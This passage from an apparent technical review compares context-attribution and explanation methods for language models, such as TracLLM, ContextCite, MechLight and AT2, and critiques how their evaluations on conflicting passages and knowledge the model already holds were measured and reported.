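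$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, but halving the error slightly more than doubles it, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm limited to the same kinds of measurement can do substantially better.

In their only experiment, which is very small, a model with 1 billion parameters reads 12 short news items and answers a question about the colour of a coating. One item reports that the coating turns blue when heated. They removed that item directly and estimated only the effects of removing the other 11, which were irrelevant to the question. They acknowledge that removing all 12 in turn may be faster than estimating at this size. The theory is promising for long prompts, but this test doesn't show how well it would estimate the effects of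 removing sentences that matter to the answer.

### Searching a long document

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) finds the $K$ most important texts in a document without scoring every one. It splits the document into somewhat more than $K$ groups, scores each group as a whole, keeps the best $K$, halves those and repeats. With 200 texts and $K = 5$, it scores at most 58 groups.

The search misses any text whose effect the group scores don't detect. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking whether Alice or Charlie is taller when one text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text alone makes the answer likely. Shapley values split the credit between the two texts, which lowers the score of each. TracLLM therefore averages only about the largest 20% of a text's contributions over the random orders. It also combines several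 scoring methods by taking the highest score. These changes help the search, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the answer's probability.

The main TracLLM experiments test how well methods find planted text, and one shows that leave-one-out handles repetition badly. In that experiment, the researchers chose five random places in each document and inserted an instruction to give a certain wrong answer. On one set of documents, only 17% of the passages that leave-one-out ranked highest contained the instruction, compared with 94% for TracLLM. But showing the model each passage by itself also reached 94%, and took 4 seconds per document instead of TracLLM's 404. TracLLM's search is more useful when an answer depends on several texts together.

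*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the prompt intact and computes Shapley values by deleting entries from a lookup table, which takes little compute. For each word in the passage, the table stores a vector representing the text before that word. To explain a word of the answer, the method computes the same kind of vector for the text before that word and finds the nearest stored vectors. A passage word gets credit if it matches the answer word and follows similar text.

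TokenShapley is good at finding where an answer's words came from. On a dataset where people had marked the source passage of short phrases, it chose the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama-3-8B, compared with 83.9% for a method based on the similarity of internal vectors. But a model can use a passage without copying words from it. If the model answers with the letter "D", for example, nothing in the passage about Alice's letter matches that answer.

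### When the model already knows the fact

On the RACE question about where to find water, a large language model could choose "almost everywhere" without reading the passage. Suppose it gives that answer a probability of 0.96 with the sentence that states it and 0.93 without (all probabilities here are invented). Leave-one-out then gives the sentence a score of $\log(0.96/0.93) = 0.03$. For a model that knew nothing about water, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.20, giving a score of 1.56, even though the sentence supports the answer equally well in both cases.

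Cohen-Wang and colleagues had noted that this behaviour might be unintuitive. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested it on ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity with a passage of six segments. Three segments came from texts used to train the models further, and three from texts kept out of that training. GPT-4o helped select relevant segments and joined them into one document. The researchers compared each base model with its further-trained version. Without any passage, LLaMA 3 8B answered 42.2% of the questions correctly before this training and 76.6% after it.

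Their measures of sufficiency and necessity resemble DeYoung and colleagues' tests but use accuracy over all questions instead of the probability of one answer. They compute both on the base model:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{top removed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

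If accuracy were 40% with no passage, 60% with the full passage, 55% with only the top segments, and 50% with those segments removed, sufficiency would be 0.75 and necessity would be 0.5.

To compare the rankings before and after training, they use rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d \ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

where $A_d$ is the share of segments that the two top-$d$ lists have in common. With $\rho = 0.5$, half of the total weight is on whether both rankings put the same segment first. These are the results for LLaMA 3 8B:

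| Method | Sufficiency, top 1 | Necessity, top 1 | Sufficiency, top 3 | Necessity, top 3 | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The rank agreement is lower than it looks, because two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.31 to 0.33 on average. A method's ranking of the segments before training therefore does little to predict its ranking afterwards. On two Qwen models, the agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell after training, as expected if the model relied less on the passage. TokenShapley's scores hardly changed, presumably because they don't measure changes in the answer's probability.

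The sufficiency and necessity values are less reliable. Removing TracLLM's top segment eliminated 75% of the passage's benefit, but removing its top three eliminated only 38%, and removing more evidence shouldn't normally do less harm. Every value for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is also a rounded multiple of one eighth. This would happen if the whole passage had helped LLaMA very little, in which case a handful of questions could change the results.

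Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to tell the two sources apart. They converted each method's scores into labels, broadly by treating a low-scoring segment as something the model already knew. The best result, from TokenShapley on LLaMA, was 52% correct labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

This failure was probably unavoidable. The test only used questions that the further-trained model answered correctly without a passage but the base model didn't. The further-trained model can answer these questions without any of the six segments, so a faithful removal score should be low for unfamiliar segments too. The paper also describes the questions and answers as drawn from the training data. If the model learned the answers themselves, even a segment it had never seen would be unnecessary.

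### Whether a low score is a mistake

Trinh and colleagues define a segment as important if it helps the model reach the correct answer. Under this definition, a score near zero for a supporting segment is an error, and they warn that a system could discard evidence that someone needs to check the answer. This worry is reasonable for citations, but the definition excludes segments that misled the model into a wrong answer, which may be what someone debugging the model is looking for.

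ContextCite and leave-one-out estimate how much the answer depends on a sentence being in the prompt. If the model would have given the same answer without the sentence about water, that sentence correctly gets a low score. The low score doesn't show that the sentence is irrelevant to the question or that the model did not use it. The model may have taken "almost everywhere" from the passage even though it could also have answered from memory. As when a passage states the answer twice, either source is sufficient, but here one of them is in the model's parameters and can't be deleted.

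Running the model without the passage helps to interpret a low score. If the answer remains just as likely, the model can produce it from memory or a good guess, so low scores for every sentence are expected. If the answer becomes much less likely even though no single sentence scored high, the passage probably contains the evidence more than once. Neither result shows whether the model used the passage or its memory when both were available. Passages that contradict the model's memory can show this, because the two sources then lead to different answers.

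For RACE, the problem should vary between questions. A model can answer a question about water and clouds from general knowledge, but it needs the passage to know why Alice returned her letter, unless that question was in its training data.

### When the model reasons in writing first

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which the passage mentions a man's year of birth and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite can trace the first sentence to the passage, but it may find no source for the second. When it removes parts of the passage, it keeps the text the model has already written, so the model can still work out the age from "born in 1990." The score correctly measures the passage's direct effect on the second sentence but misses its indirect effect through the first.

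Deleting the passage sentence and having the model write its reasoning again would capture both effects. However, the model can reason differently each time, so each deletion would need many runs to separate its effect from chance variation.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, instead combine the direct effects. Their method, CAGE, uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or written by the model. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. These are the links of a graph. The influence of a prompt sentence on the answer is the sum over all paths between them, where each path counts as the product of its links. If the matrix $A$ holds the links, the total influences are

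$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

In an invented example, the prompt gives a man's year of birth and the current year, and the model writes two sentences. The first, "He was born in 1990", depends 0.9 on the year of birth and 0.1 on the current year. The second, "He is 34 years old", depends 0.1 on the year of birth, 0.3 on the current year and 0.6 on the first sentence. If we count only the second sentence's direct links to the prompt, the current year looks three times as important as the year of birth. If we also count the links through the first sentence, the year of birth gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the current year gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

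Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct links alone, using five attribution methods and up to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they measured how many of the relevant sentences received a fair share of the total score. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, improving the result by 40% on average and by 134% at most.

But this measure is too easy to satisfy. A sentence counts as covered if its share is between half and one and a half times an equal split among the relevant sentences. With three relevant sentences and two irrelevant ones between them, a method that gave all five the same score of 0.2 would get full marks, because 0.2 is within the permitted range of 0.17 to 0.5. Adding up many paths may spread the scores more evenly, which could explain part of the improvement.

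The deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order from highest score to lowest and measured how quickly the model's original output became unlikely. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, which covered arithmetic problems, questions that require several steps, and a task of repeating facts. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two tasks.

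CAGE's rescaling has two drawbacks for reading questions. It sets negative scores to zero, so Alice's excuse could no longer count against D. It also makes the links into every sentence add up to 1, so all of the credit always ends up with the prompt. If the model wrote "water is found almost everywhere" from memory, CAGE would still divide that sentence's influence among the sentences of the prompt.

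## Passages that contradict what a language model remembers

When a passage contradicts what a model remembers, the model's answer shows which of the two it used, so a heatmap can be checked against a known correct explanation. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) build their tests on such passages in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*.

One of their questions is the unfinished sentence "Newport County A.F.C. is headquartered in", which the model completes with "Newport" when it has no passage. The researchers then add a passage that says the football club is headquartered in Ankara, Turkey. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight passage words, above all "Ankara". If it still answers "Newport", it presumably relied on memory, and the passage words should score lower.

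An answer of "Ankara" is stronger evidence than an answer of "Newport", because the passage describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales" and the model could have copied "Newport" from there. Sun and colleagues meant to drop passages that reveal the remembered answer, but this one remained. Some answers counted as memory may therefore have come from the passage, which would make every explanation method look worse than it is.

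### False and irrelevant passages

The study uses four set-ups:

| Set-up | What the passages claim | Possible answers in them |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara | Ankara |
| Irrelevant | World Wrestling Entertainment has its headquarters in Santiago | Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara; Newport County is based in Calgary | Ankara, Calgary |
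| Mixed | the Santiago passage, then the Ankara passage | Santiago, Ankara |

The explanation should show whether the model used the passage or, when there are two, which one it used. Sun and colleagues also repeat the two-passage set-ups with the passages in reverse order.

The questions come from four existing datasets. Passages in World Capital and CounterFact are one short sentence, such as "The capital of Afghanistan is Valletta". Those in ConflictQA and Fakepedia, the source of the Newport County example, are longer. The paper gives average passage lengths without a unit, but they are evidently in characters, since World Capital's average is 37.9 and the sentence about Afghanistan has 38 characters. Fakepedia's passages average 704.5 characters, which is still only about 110 to 120 words.

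The five models are GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### Ablation, gradients and two ways of choosing a head

All four methods that Sun and colleagues compare explain the answer the model gave. If the answer has several tokens, they explain only the first.

Token ablation replaces each token in turn with the padding token, which normally fills unused space, and records how far the answer's logit falls. Integrated gradients starts from an input of only padding tokens and sums each token's signed scores. It uses only 10 steps here, far fewer than language models usually need, so the method may work better than these results suggest.

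The other two methods each display the attention weights of a single head. The first, which I will call last-layer attention, uses the head in the model's last layer that adds most to the answer's logit. The second, the researchers' own method, MechLight, searches the heads in every layer and uses the one that most favours the model's answer over a rival answer.

Let $r^{(l,h)}$ be the vector that head $h$ in layer $l$ adds at the position where the model produces its answer. Let $W_a$ be the output vector for answer $a$, whose dot product with the model's final vector gives the answer's logit. The head's score for answer $a$ against rival $b$ is

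$$S^{(l,h)} = W_a \cdot r^{(l,h)} - W_b \cdot r^{(l,h)}$$

Suppose one head adds 3.0 to the logit of "Ankara" and 2.9 to that of "Newport", perhaps because it promotes city names in general. A second head adds 1.5 to "Ankara" and subtracts 0.5 from "Newport". The first head adds more to the logit of "Ankara", but it widens the gap between the two answers by only 0.1, while the second widens it by 2.0. MechLight would therefore choose the second head, because it uses a contrastive target to select a head instead of to score words.

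Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) introduced the scoring method in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* and also tested whether such heads affect the answer. They took one head that promoted remembered answers and multiplied its output by −0.7. In 86% of the examples that the model had answered from memory, this switched its answer to the one in the passage. The result shows that a single head can have a large effect, but not that 86% of the remembered answers depended on this head, because the negative factor reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it.

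MechLight's score counts only what a head adds directly to the logits, and later layers can cancel that contribution. The heatmap shows only the head's attention weights, not each position's effect on the two answers, so a word that favours "Newport" can look just as important as one that favours "Ankara". Multiplying each weight by that effect would distinguish them with little extra computation.

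### Identifying the source of the answer

To test whether an explanation reveals the source, Sun and colleagues take the five highest scores among the passage tokens and measure how much they reduce uncertainty about where the answer came from:

$$\frac{I(Y; X)}{H(Y)}$$

$Y$ is the source of the answer and $X$ is the list of five scores. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the source before seeing the scores, and $I(Y;X)$ is how much of that uncertainty the scores remove. A value of 0 means the scores give no information about the source, and 1 means they always identify it.

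With one conflicting passage, token ablation typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty and MechLight removed 16.5%, while integrated gradients and last-layer attention each removed about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, and token ablation removed 17.9%. The other two methods again left most of it.

These percentages are probably too high. For each example, the calculation finds the five others with the most similar scores and counts how many of their answers came from each source. Five neighbours can't split evenly, and they often split very unevenly by chance. If half of the answers came from each source, random scores would still appear to remove about 17% of the uncertainty, which is about the same as MechLight's result with one passage. The 9% for integrated gradients and last-layer attention is lower than random scores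 should get, so it is hard to reconcile with the calculation as the paper describes it.

The order of the methods has better support than the percentages. Sun and colleagues also train a small classifier to predict the source from the five scores, testing it on new examples before training it on them. Random scores would give this classifier no lasting advantage, and its results show similar trends. A comparison of ranks, which checks whether passage words rank higher when the answer came from the passage than when it came from memory, also shows similar trends. MechLight passed this check for more combinations of model and dataset than any other method. Ablation often passed too but varied much more, while the differences for integrated gradients and last-layer attention were close to zero and often negative.

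MechLight may have had an advantage, though. It's unclear from the formulas whether it picks a new head for each example or one head for all the answers from the same source. If it picks one head per source, the scores for passage answers and memory answers would come from different heads, and a classifier could learn to tell the heads apart even if neither heatmap were informative.

All the methods appeared to do better with irrelevant passages. Sun and colleagues conclude that explanations are better at showing where an answer came from when the passage is off-topic. Another possible reason is that models rarely copy an answer from an irrelevant passage. If only 10% of the answers came from the passage, random scores would appear to remove about 33% of the uncertainty, and the classifier would also have an easier task because it could usually guess "memory".

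### Finding the word the model copied

When the model answers "Ankara", the explanation should rank that word first. Sun and colleagues measure this by the reciprocal of the answer's rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth.

| Method | One conflicting passage | Two conflicting passages |
|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 0.345 (median) | 0.526 (mean) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 (median) | 0.436 (mean) |
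| Token ablation | 0.175 (median) | not stated |
| Last-layer attention | 0.147 (mean) | 0.162 (mean) |

For comparison, a random ranking of 20 tokens, roughly the length of a World Capital passage and question, would average 0.18.

Integrated gradients is much better at finding the word a model copied from the passage than at telling whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. It often ranks the copied word near the top, so the paper's conclusion that it provides "no value" for understanding how a model uses its passage is too strong. It could rank the copied word highly and still fail to identify the answer's source if its highest scores are about as large when the model answers from memory.

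Searching the passage for the model's answer would rank "Ankara" first every time, without using any information about the model. The test can therefore detect bad explanations, but passing it isn't evidence of a good explanation when the answer doesn't appear in the passage, as with the RACE question about why Alice returned her letter, where the reason is not a word that an attention head could copy.

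Sun and colleagues also inspected 50 failures per dataset, in which the model copied the answer but the top five words didn't include it. On the datasets with short passages, about a third of the failures highlighted punctuation or words such as "The". About half of the failures on ConflictQA and a third on Fakepedia highlighted names or descriptions near the answer. Many failures highlighted the question itself. This may be faithful, since the model can't answer without the question, but it doesn't help anyone find the answer in the passage.

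### Longer inputs and the order of the passages

The explanations mostly got worse as the passages got longer. On ConflictQA, with about 590 characters per conflicting passage, all four methods had difficulty ranking the answer among the top ten tokens. Ablation also did poorly on Fakepedia. Some decline is inevitable because a longer passage has more words that can outrank the answer. With irrelevant passages, however, the methods located the answer slightly better in long passages than in short ones. Two Fakepedia passages together have only about 230 words, far fewer than Jain and Wallace's news stories, so the methods could do worse on documents of ordinary length.

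With two long passages, the methods also showed opposite position biases. MechLight and last-layer attention tended to rank words from the first passage higher, while ablation and integrated gradients tended to rank words from the second higher, which is closer to the question. Both biases appeared even when the answer came from the other passage. Reversing the passages didn't remove them, so they depend more on position than on content.

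Sun and colleagues suggest two causes for these biases. The models may be sensitive to position, and the biases were indeed strongest in the Pythia models. The methods may also introduce biases, for example by using padding as a baseline. Model sensitivity alone can't easily explain the results, because the methods favour opposite passages on the same models. Whatever the cause, a method is misleading if it ranks one passage higher when the answer is known to come from the other.

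Someone explaining an answer from two documents could swap their order and compute the scores again. If the answer stays the same but the highest scores move to the other document, the scores are suspect. If the answer changes, the two sets of scores explain different answers, so comparing them reveals less about bias.

### Standard tests of faithfulness

The paper makes two inconsistent remarks about faithfulness. In the results for one passage, Sun and colleagues are surprised that integrated gradients and last-layer attention reveal so little about the source, because both score high on faithfulness. In the results for two passages, they say the better performance of ablation and MechLight supports a link between faithfulness and usefulness. Sun repeats both remarks in the thesis.

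The appendix gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency for two models, two datasets and two set-ups, or eight comparisons. This is how often each method came first:

| Method | Best comprehensiveness | Best sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Token ablation | 3 | 3 |
| Last-layer attention | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 |
| MechLight | 0 | 4 |

Comprehensiveness partly supports the first remark, but last-layer attention came first only on the Qwen model and came last in all four comparisons on the Pythia model. Sufficiency gives the second remark some support. Comprehensiveness gives it none, since MechLight never ranked higher than third on that measure. The comparison between ablation and integrated gradients may be the most telling, because their comprehensiveness scores were within 4% of each other in every case, although ablation was much better at revealing the source.

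The scores are also implausibly large. The formula measures the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability, and the table includes falls of more than 800 for a single answer, which would mean dividing the probability by a number with hundreds of digits. The actual calculation must have differed from the formula, so the table is weak evidence for either remark.

### Why the choice of head matters

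MechLight and last-layer attention both show the weights of one head, but MechLight located the answer far better. Attention weights can therefore contain useful information about the answer, even though raw attention gave poor results. Some heads evidently attend to the word that the model copies, but averaging or picking the wrong head can obscure this.

The comparison doesn't show which part of MechLight's selection makes the difference. MechLight searches every layer instead of only the last, and it uses a gap between two logits instead of one logit. There may be a third difference, because the paper's text describes last-layer attention as an average over the weights from all other tokens, while its formula takes only the weights from the position that produces the answer. If the researchers used the average, this could explain part of last-layer attention's poor performance. Testing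 a version of MechLight limited to the last layer, and one without the rival answer, would have separated these effects.

MechLight also requires a rival answer. The false passages supply one, as does a multiple-choice question, where one could contrast the letters D and A. For an open question about an ordinary passage, someone would have to choose the rival, and a different choice could lead to a different head and heatmap.

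### Learning how much to trust each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use all the heads but learn how much each one should count. Their method, AT2, gives part $s$ of the input the score

$$a_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh} \, \bar{\alpha}_{lh}(s)$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to that part, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ is the same for every input. With equal coefficients, this would be ordinary averaged attention.

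The researchers fit the coefficients using ablations, in which they remove random parts of a training example's input and record the log-odds of the model's original answer. They adjust the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining parts correlates as closely as possible with those log-odds. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, so it takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model. Explaining a new answer then requires no ablations. On Llama-3.1-8B, computing the scores took less than half as long as one ordinary run of the model and about an eighth as long as one backward pass.

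One example shows why the heads need different coefficients. Given a passage about an American football game, the model lists a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to exactly those numbers in the passage, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to apparently unrelated words. The largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread more evenly across Llama's layers, so there is no obvious layer to recommend for every model.

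Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and three sets of questions, with 400 examples from each, using the same two deletion tests as for ContextCite. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. It was about as good as ContextCite's approach, which needs many ablations for each example. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

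They also used the scores to shorten the input. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, keeping only the highest-scoring passages and asking again improved the model's answers more than choosing passages with 32 ablations per question did.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradients, because AT2 is both trained and tested on ablations, and the gradient baseline ignores the sign of each score. The stronger result is that fixed coefficients on attention weights can predict the effects of deletions on new examples, which would be impossible if the weights were unrelated to what the model uses. But AT2 also shares ablation's weaknesses, including low scores for passages that repeat information the model learned in training.

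Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention doesn't account for interactions between parts of the input, and that it reflects all the likely next words. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both. On a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, AT2 would therefore give the same attribution scores for A and D. MechLight can give different heatmaps for different pairs of letters, since the pair determines which attention head it uses. Sun and colleagues didn't include AT2 in their comparison, so it isn't known how well AT2 would identify the source of an answer.

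### Beyond contradictions

With false passages, we can tell whether an answer came from the passage or the model's memory only because the two contradict each other. These tests therefore don't measure how well the methods work when passage and memory agree, which is when Trinh and colleagues found attribution scores unreliable. They also don't cover long written answers or questions that require several passages together. The models tested are also small by current standards. Sun and colleagues suggest that much larger models may spread the work over more attention heads, in which case the weights of a single head would explain less.

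Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object to testing with contradictory passages for another reason. When a model reads "Ankara" but remembers "Newport", the test may measure how the model resolves the conflict instead of where its answer came from. They therefore make only one source available at a time, either the passage or the model's memory. If the model can name a person or place without the passage, they remove every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to rely on memory. If the model can't, they leave the name in.

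Probes trained to predict the source from the internal vectors of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of about 0.96 at best. Classifiers that saw only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some, but not most, of the probes' performance.

The probes also worked on contradictory passages, where the model could have drawn on either the passage or its memory, and did better there than an earlier probe designed for such conflicts. This suggests that they detect whether the model used the passage, not just whether the answer appears in it. A probe therefore looks more promising than a heatmap for finding out whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, although no one has compared the two on the same examples. A probe can't show which words of the passage the model used.
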